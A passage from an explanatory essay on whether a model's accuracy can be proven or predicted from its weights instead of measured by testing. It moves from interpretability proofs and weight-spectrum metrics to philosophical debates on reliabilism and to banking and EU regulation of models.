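The tester has to draw the cases independently and choose the model before the test. A developer who tries 100 models on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best has had 100 chances of a lucky score, and a margin of error that covers all 100 models at once is 6.4 points. The guarantee also covers only cases from the same source. A test on patients from two hospitals guarantees nothing about accuracy at a third, where the patients may differ (distribution shift).

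Ruling out rare failures takes much larger tests. If a model fails at a rate *q*, the chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *q* is about 3/*n*. A thousand tests without a failure therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. With the same confidence, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Few hospitals could find three million X-rays with reliable diagnoses, so a guarantee derived from the weights would be valuable.

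### Proving accuracy from the weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for very small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns an accuracy that the model cannot fall below. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

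Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. Each was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but with a single layer. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. This gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of how the network works.

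To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the networks did the task. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each number in the input contributes to the output. In these networks, each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the network copied whatever it attended to. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 48, the 50 gets about 92 percent of the attention, so the network outputs 50.

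With this explanation, most inputs don't need to be checked separately. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this type gets the input 12, 31, 50, 48 right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right, each containing 50, 48 and at most one other number from the list. The proof then has to check only on the order of 64³, or 262,000, cases. If a network fails on one of the simpler inputs, the proof counts all the inputs that depend on it as wrong, even though the network may get many of them right, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy.

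Still shorter proofs skip more of the calculation and assume the worst about what they skip. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check simpler inputs only | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Skip more of the calculation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

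The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The saving is larger when the model takes 20 numbers instead of four. Running every input would then take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, while the second proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy.

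Sampling would still have measured accuracy more closely than the proof did. A test on 1,000 random inputs would have measured the accuracy of the 20-number networks to within 4.3 points, with a 5 percent chance of an unlucky sample. The proof removes that chance, but its guarantee of 88.4 percent is 11 points below the 99.5 percent that Gross and colleagues themselves estimated by sampling. The proof doesn't help with rare failures either, since its guarantee allows failure on one input in nine.

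### Why the guarantees weaken in larger models

A proof about a deep network has to follow errors from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for the largest possible error after layer *l*:

ε*ₗ* ≤ *K* ε*ₗ*₋₁ + δ

Here δ is the error that the simplified description introduces at this layer, and *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an incoming error. With *K* = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 10.2, about a thousand times the error from one layer. In a real network many errors would probably cancel out, but nobody can assume this in a proof without explaining why it happens.

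Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem with a single layer. They replaced several of its weight matrices with simple, close approximations. The worst-case error of the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy fell to almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Later researchers extended the method to networks that learned group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes addition on a clock face. *Interactions between crosscoder features* studies a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories. Its proofs use a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. In principle, this removes the need to write a new proof by hand for every model, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything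 useful about the whole model. The method gave informative bounds only within single layers.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves how closely a sparse autoencoder matches the layer it describes in GPT-2 and similar models when someone rewords the input. The software cannot yet handle a full model, so it checks one layer at a time. Training an autoencoder with this check in mind cut the largest possible mismatch by about 90 percent. But of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three were certain to stay among the most active after rewording. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token 21 percent of the time.

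These results are far from proofs about the models people use. The informative guarantees for whole models cover small networks on mathematical tasks, and leading language models are many thousands of times larger than the story-writing model.

### Calculating an average without running the model

Researchers can avoid worst-case assumptions if they accept an estimate instead of a proof. Suppose a neuron applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to an input drawn from the standard bell curve. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random draws would typically miss this value by about 0.006, while the formula gives it without running the neuron.

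Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extended this idea to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their algorithm starts with the average and spread of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them. More accurate versions also track how far the activity departs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm's average squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of that from sampling with the same amount of computation. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, where testing needs the most cases.

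However, the networks had random weights and had not learned anything. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center name board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as areas where such a description exists, but nobody has one for the X-rays a hospital will receive next year.

### Predicting accuracy from patterns in the weights

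Another approach is to look for statistical signs of accuracy in a model's weights. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained 120,000 small image classifiers with different training settings, 30,000 on each of four image datasets. They reduced each classifier's 4,970 weights to 56 statistics, such as the average and variance of the weights in each layer. They then trained another model to predict a classifier's test accuracy from these statistics. On classifiers it had not seen, its predictions accounted for 98 to 99 percent of the variation in accuracy.

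Part of this task was easy because many of the classifiers had learned almost nothing. On a set of animal and vehicle pictures, a single number in the final layer separated these near-random classifiers from the rest for two of the three training algorithms.

The predictor did less well on unfamiliar classifiers. When it had learned from classifiers trained on one set of pictures and was tested on classifiers trained on another, it ordered about 80 to 90 percent of pairs correctly. For a much larger type of network, it managed only 64 to 80 percent, and its rankings matched training accuracy slightly better than test accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that it was using training accuracy as a stand-in for test accuracy, which had worked on small classifiers because the two hardly differed.

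The predictor also relied on earlier tests. For each set of pictures, it learned from the measured test accuracies of 15,000 classifiers, so it could replace a test of a new classifier only because researchers had already tested thousands of similar ones. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) follows the same procedure with programs that learn by trial and error. It first scored the programs by running them in unfamiliar environments, then trained a network to predict the scores from the programs' weights.

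Some later methods, including several compared in *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), use the network's responses to specially chosen inputs as well as its weights. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) reports that most tests of such methods involve networks far smaller than those in use, and introduces a collection of networks with up to 86 million parameters each.

### A formula instead of a trained predictor

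*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) seems to avoid this dependence on measured accuracy, because its formula comes from a theory about well-trained networks. For each weight matrix *W*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney calculate the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*, which show how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. In trained networks, the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ is roughly proportional to λ^(−α). Eigenvalues twice as large are therefore about a quarter as common if α is 2, and a sixteenth as common if α is 4. The theory associates a smaller α with a better model.

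A version of α that gives more weight to layers with large eigenvalues accounted for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in reported test error within four series of image classifiers. The series were small, with 4 to 19 models each. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing models of different designs. The original GPT, which OpenAI had trained on deficient data, also scored better on the weighted measure than the much more capable GPT-2 of the same size. However, many of GPT's unweighted exponents were unusually large, which did indicate a problem with the model.

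Mahoney later helped to retest the measure in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026). Low values are supposed to indicate better models, and on the old classifiers they generally did, with a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.87. On a broader set of classifiers, with the weights available in May 2026, the correlation was +0.53, so the measure tended to rate worse models as better. Even within ResNet, one of the original series, the correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.20. Wilson and colleagues think developers may have tuned the newer weights so finely that the old signs of quality no longer apply.

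A newly proposed measure is based on the final layer and depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1, while 4, 1 and ¼ give 1.75, and lower is better. The measure's correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across the newer image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models in each family, chance could produce correlations as large as the last two. The overall correlation was close to zero for two other kinds of image classifier, those trained with dropout and those built as transformers.

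The new measure also depends on accuracy measurements. Its formula can only compare models trained on the same data, because only then do the terms that involve the right answers cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues used it to follow image classifiers during training, they had to set one of its constants by finding the point where test error was lowest. They also had to compare the measure with measured accuracies to discover that it fails for dropout models. Someone with a new type of network would have to make the same comparison before trusting it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also warns that a model can have an α near 2, the value usually associated with the best performance, and still do poorly on new cases.

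### Accuracy as a relation to the world

There is a general reason why these methods keep needing outside information. Written out in full, a model's accuracy is

accuracy(θ, *D*) = the chance that *f*_θ(*x*) = *y* when (*x*, *y*) is drawn from *D*

where θ stands for the parameters, *f*_θ is the function they define, and *D* is a source of cases with their right answers. Someone who inspects the model has θ but not *D*. Suppose a model answers 92 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If the right answer to every question were reversed, the same parameters would have an accuracy of 8 percent. No calculation that starts from θ alone can produce both figures, so the parameters do not determine accuracy. The inspector also needs a specification of the right answers or examples of them.

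Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, without tools or the names of the classes. One classifier recognised ten kinds of animal and vehicle with 82 percent accuracy. Claude correctly worked out which outputs stood for vehicles and which for animals. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs and renumbered the labels to match, which left the accuracy unchanged. Claude still found the two groups, but it gave the wrong meaning to every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it remembered the usual order. Nothing in the weights records that output 2 now means "airplane". If scored with the old labels, the reordered classifier would get nearly all the vehicles wrong.

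Another classifier identified types of land in satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy. Claude mistook it for a classifier of animal photographs, a task on which it would have been useless.

Training shapes a model's weights to fit a particular set of data, so the weights carry evidence about those data and about how well training went. Claude correctly inferred from one network's weights that training had stopped after about three updates. That network was only 36 percent accurate. Martin and colleagues accept that judging a model without data may be impossible in the worst case, but they want a theory for the models that people actually train.

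This reply shows that weights can be good evidence of accuracy, especially of very low accuracy, but not that they are enough on their own. Unterthiner and colleagues can state that accuracy is a fixed function of the weights only because they hold the source of the data fixed, and they had to measure accuracy to learn that function. The evidence also concerns the data used in training, which may be a poor guide to the intended use, as the pneumonia records were.

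Even supporters of inspection do not generally propose it as a replacement for testing. Lee and colleagues, for example, expect interpretation to deepen and extend benchmarks. Ahmed describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 percent of a small language model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The researchers knew that the edit had succeeded because they ran the test.

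### Arithmetic and diagnosis

In arithmetic, mathematics defines the correct answer. Suppose a model has learned to add two whole numbers by computing *a* + 1.001*b* and rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. The error before rounding is 0.001*b*, so the answer is right when *b* is below 500 and wrong from 500 upwards. An inspector can prove this for every *a* without running the model.

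Inspection is better than testing here. If every test case had a value of *b* below 100, the model would get a perfect score no matter how many cases there were, and the tester would have no sign that it fails on larger numbers. But the inspector still needs to know how people will use the model. Its accuracy is 100 percent if *b* is always below 100, and 50 percent if *b* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999. Gross and colleagues also had to decide how likely each input was, and assumed that all inputs were equally likely.

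Diagnosis has no such specification. No formula defines which X-rays show pneumonia, and a hospital that had one would not need a learned model. This problem remains even when a model is transparent. The invented Model B responds only to a hospital tag, so one sentence describes it completely, but determining its accuracy at a given hospital still requires finding out how often patients with each tag are ill there.

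An inspector could try to use a list of 1,000 X-rays and their diagnoses as the missing specification, and then prove from the weights how many the model gets right. Running the model on those X-rays would be easier and would give the exact number. To infer the model's accuracy on future patients from that number, the inspector would still need Hoeffding's inequality and a random sample from the right source.

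A hospital can still specify part of what it wants, such as that the tag must not affect the diagnosis. If the tag is a separate input and every weight attached to it is zero, an inspector can prove that the model meets this requirement for every patient, including patients at future hospitals. The proof does not establish accuracy, because a program that labels every patient healthy also meets the requirement. The doctors' knowledge that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia was also a partial specification. It was enough to find fault with the asthma rule, but not to calculate how many of the model's predictions would be wrong.

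## Whether measured reliability is enough without understanding

A model's weights do not show which answers are right, so inspecting the model can rarely replace measuring its reliability. Philosophers disagree about whether good measurements make inspection unnecessary. Beisbart notes in the October 2026 encyclopedia entry that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field. Philosophers in this debate rely largely on older arguments about drugs, scientific instruments and computer simulations.

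### The case for measurement

People who think measurement is enough can argue as follows:

1. A model deserves to be used for a task if it does the task better than the available alternatives.
2. Tests and trials can show that it does, even if nobody knows how it works.
3. In fields such as medicine, test results are more trustworthy than theories about why something works.
4. So once a model has passed good tests for a task, its opacity is no reason to reject it.

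Drugs are the usual example of premise 2. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

The history of medicine also supports premise 3. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

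Choosing a readable model can also harm patients if it is less accurate. Suppose an opaque model misses 5 percent of cancers and a readable one misses 8 percent. Among 10,000 people with cancer, the readable model misses 300 more. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to authors who have suggested that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to take this into account. An accurate model doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it. In Rudin's view, the loss of accuracy is also often small or absent.

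*Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, examines how far the parallel with medicine goes. One useful parallel is that regulators approve a drug for stated uses and could limit a model in the same way. On this view, the pneumonia network reliably predicted deaths under usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home. That describes the data fairly, but the team learned that asthmatic patients were a problem for deciding whom to send home only by reading a rule.

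### Other means to the same ends

Hospitals and banks want more from a model than accuracy, but Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that this doesn't make understanding the model necessary. People often want an interpretable model for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues found the cost-predicting algorithm's racial bias without reading its parameters.

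Krishnan also doubts that tracing a network's computation would justify its answers. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons are firing. But inspection can produce more useful information than that. Although "asthma lowers the risk of death" does not justify any prediction, the doctors knew enough to object once they read it.

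Krishnan's argument works best when people can say in advance what they want. A health system that wants Black and White patients with the same illnesses to get the same help can measure whether they do. But the pneumonia team wanted to avoid dangerous mistakes of any kind, and no single test can check for all of them. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the idea of interpretability.

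Grote, Genin and Sullivan write in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that Krishnan also accepts that transparency matters for public trust and scientific discovery. They doubt the exception for discovery, because scientists have to test any hypothesis a model suggests anyway, and it may prove fruitful even if it has little to do with how the model works.

### Trusting a reliable process

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person with good eyesight can justifiably believe that a bus is ahead without knowing how the retina works. Likewise, medical staff can trust the chemotherapy dose that an opaque program recommends if the program is reliable.

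A run of correct answers could still be luck, so Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulation:

- developers have compared the program's results with known solutions and experimental data;
- the results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model;
- the methods behind it have a history of successes and failures that people can examine;
- experts in the field have evaluated it.

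Durán and Jongsma do not think a heatmap or similar explanation can replace these indicators. Another program produces the heatmap, and a doctor who cannot follow the network probably cannot follow that program either, so the doctor needs a reason to trust it too.

This is a good objection to relying on a post hoc explanation whose faithfulness nobody has checked. But researchers can test explanation methods on models with planted shortcuts, so a method can build a track record too. The objection also does not apply to readable models. The three if-then rules that Rudin compared with COMPAS are the model itself, and people can read them without a second program.

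Durán and Jongsma also suggest adding transparency to the indicators of reliability, and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's main claim, that reliability can justify trust without transparency.

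A justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a program reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma use this case to show that doctors can accept the same prediction and reasonably act differently. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* draws a similar distinction between belief and action, and argues that when using a model requires moral justification, people need to build robust human processes around its outputs.

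The theory is less helpful when a doctor and a model disagree. It implies that the doctor should defer if the model is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that hospitals and others already use models for serious decisions without knowing whether the model or the person is better. More measurement could answer that question without requiring anyone to understand the model.

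### Which cases a track record covers

A more basic difficulty is that a track record is evidence only about cases like those in it. Critics can build an argument on this:

1. A record supports a new prediction only if the new case resembles the recorded ones in the respects that affect the model's accuracy.
2. Those respects depend partly on what the model responds to.
3. People do not fully know what an opaque model responds to.
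4. So they cannot always tell which new cases its record covers.

Two patients may have the same age, symptoms and scan but live in different postcodes. A model that ignores postcodes treats them identically, so its record on patients like the first is good evidence of how reliable it will be for the second, but that record may not be good evidence if the model uses postcodes.

Véliz and colleagues describe a model that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When a scan is unclear, the model leans towards a serious form for patients who live near a toxic factory. This is correct at first, but if the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may still exaggerate the danger for people in that postcode. Some of them may then have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them.

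A hospital that knew about the postcode would have a reason to recheck the model when the factory closed. Without that knowledge, the closure would seem irrelevant to a program that reads scans. Ordinary monitoring may not help, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can see whether it would have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial could reveal the overtreatment.

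In many other situations, defenders of measurement can reasonably reply that testers who draw a random sample from the intended use do not have to judge which cases are alike, because the sample contains each common kind in roughly the right proportion. Local tests can also reveal differences between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma accept that the cancer-treatment program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, but each hospital could have run its own test. However, nobody can sample next year's patients, so the critics' argument still holds when conditions change and the outcomes that would reveal the change are slow to appear, rare or hidden by treatment.

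Buijsman's *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* raises a related problem for reliabilism. An AI system is typically reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs. Whether a user's belief counts as justified therefore depends on how wide a range we use.

Grote and colleagues make two further criticisms of computational reliabilism. The first is that deep networks lack a mathematical theory that would give formal guarantees. The second is that the indicators based on experts and past use depend on a field already having settled standards for using such models. Courts, for example, still disagree about how much weight a judge should give an algorithm's estimate of risk.

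Grote and colleagues also discuss an argument by the philosopher Duede. We trust a scientific instrument partly because we can examine how it produces a reading, and we can assess an expert's reasoning. Duede thinks we can do neither with an opaque network, so its reliability must be of another kind. They note that Duede does not work out what that kind would be.

Measured reliability may not satisfy a person affected by a model's decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that reliability concerns a model's overall record, and that ordinary people lack the expertise to evaluate it. If a lending model is right 95 percent of the time, an applicant it has wrongly refused can't learn from that figure what went wrong.

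One position between the two sides is that a good record is enough to start using a model, and inspection is one way to find out when to set that record aside. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a process's reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to use its outputs, meaning reasons that other information can override. The asthma rule was information of this kind. It did not change the network's AUC, but it gave the team a reason not to act on the network's predictions.

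### When the missing evidence is about the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks when a model helps scientists understand something in the world. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, and that people often wrongly blame opacity.

A completely transparent model can have this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether people's individual preferences alone could segregate neighbourhoods. He put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated. Anyone can follow every move, but the model shows only that segregation *could* arise this way. Many years later, researchers tested the idea on real populations and found limited evidence for it.

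Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

- One recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the link is strong.
- Another, called deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test did not distinguish the patients who would develop it. That suggests the network partly relied on doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes the link weaker.
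- The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five photographs of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which are not evidence for the theory.

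The comparison shows that opacity alone cannot explain why we learn more from one network than another, but it is weaker evidence that opacity does not matter. The medical evidence about moles supports the melanoma network only if the network uses the mole. The skin-cancer model that relied on doctors' ink was also trained on photographs of skin, but evidence about moles could not support its use of the ink. With the dating photographs, people could see how weak the link was because they knew some of the features the network had used.

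Other philosophers object that Sullivan's claim is true only of a weak kind of understanding. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with simple models such as Schelling's and treats learned models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without giving the mechanism behind them. Someone judging fit asks a more practical question than Sullivan or Jensen, but needs the same kind of evidence about the world. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that people should demand both more outside validation and more transparency when mistakes would be more serious.

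### Proteins and loan defaults

The record of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a good argument for relying on measured reliability. The model predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it did far better than expected in a competition biologists hold every two years, and it has since predicted more than 200 million structures. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these are very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies expecting the next prediction to be correct or very nearly so.

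This record is unusually informative because biologists can determine a protein's shape by experiment, without using the model, and have done so for many thousands of proteins. Predicting a protein's shape also doesn't change how it folds, whereas a hospital that acts on a prediction may change what happens to the patient.

The record even covers some unfamiliar cases. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, uses AlphaFold as an example of a system that is accurate even when no similar structure is known. AlphaFold 2 attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, and biologists can check by experiment whether high scores go with accurate predictions. This helps them tell reliable predictions from doubtful ones without examining the model's weights.

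Users of a network that predicts protein structure still need to know some biology. Some proteins have no single stable shape, and the network's success with proteins that do have one is poor evidence that it will work on these. But a biologist can recognise this difference without understanding the network, because it is a fact about the proteins.

A system's track record matters less if people can check each output separately. AlphaGeometry, another system in Beisbart's survey, proves geometry theorems, and a reader can check the proofs. Durán (2025) discusses researchers who used a system from the company BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán asks what justified them in believing the result, and answers with computational reliabilism. But randomised trials later provided better evidence that the drug helped patients, finding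 that it reduced deaths in hospital. The system's reliability mattered mainly for deciding which drug to test.

A model of rare events is much harder to judge by its record. Suppose a bank lends to 500 large companies, one of which defaults in a typical year, and uses an opaque model to predict defaults a year ahead. Over five years, the model flags four of the five companies that default. Its measured success rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 28 to 99 percent. To narrow the margin to about 10 points either way, the bank would need about 62 defaults, or about 62 years of data.

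The bank can measure false alarms much more precisely. In the same five years, there were 2,495 cases in which a company did not default. If the model flagged 125 of them, its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point if we treat each year as a separate case. The bank would still know very little about how often the model misses a default.

Suppose the government rescued several airlines during the last recession. The records show few airline defaults, so the model has learned that airlines are safe borrowers. Its predictions for those years were correct. If the government does not rescue airlines next time, the model will understate their risk, as the pneumonia models did for asthmatic patients. Five defaults are too few to reveal this problem, and a larger record from the same years would not help because it would contain the same rescues.

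A loan officer who could read "being an airline lowers the risk" in the model might remember the rescues and ask for a correction. But the bank could not learn from reading the model what share of future defaults it will catch, and a rule that makes economic sense can still be wrong, as the surgeons' theory was.

The bank could, for example, add other banks' defaults to its own or test the model on missed payments, which are more common than defaults. But someone would again have to judge whether the other banks' borrowers are similar enough to its own, or whether companies that miss payments resemble those that default.

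### How regulators divide the work

American bank regulators ask for both kinds of evidence. In April 2026 three agencies issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which replaced guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7. It describes three parts of validating a model:

- *conceptual soundness*, which covers the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and testing during development;
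- *outcomes analysis*, which compares the model's outputs with what actually happened;
- *ongoing monitoring*, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

The agencies also warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. This warning is similar to the distinction between a model's accuracy and its fit to a problem.

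Reviewers can assess the conceptual soundness of a traditional credit model by asking whether the theory behind it makes sense. A neural network may have no such theory, so the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Neither fully replaces a review of the theory. If the bank compared its default model with another one trained on the same records, the two might agree because both had learned that airlines are safe. An interpretability measure might reveal the airline pattern, but heatmaps and similar tools have a mixed record of finding faults that nobody suspected. These substitutes are therefore weakest when the bank has few outcomes to analyse, which is also when it most needs them.

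The definition of a model covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes fixed rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A short hand-written program that refuses applicants more than 90 days behind on payments probably wouldn't count as a model, but a learned credit model would, even if people could read it.

According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance keeps the three parts of validation from 2011 but describes them much more briefly. It also puts less emphasis on organisationally separating the people who validate a model from those who build it. The agencies now consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion.

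SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. For these, the agencies leave banks to apply their general risk controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announced a planned request for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

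The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, instead sets separate requirements for high-risk systems in three articles. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems include most of those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but the bank's default model would not be high-risk on that ground because it assesses companies.

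Under the original Act, these articles were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

SR 26-2 directs a bank's own experts to examine how a model was designed, while Article 13 mainly concerns what users can do with a model's output and does not require the model to be simple enough to read. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it, and stay aware of automation bias. Being aware of that bias may not be enough, since radiologists in experiments often followed wrong suggestions even when they had an explanation.
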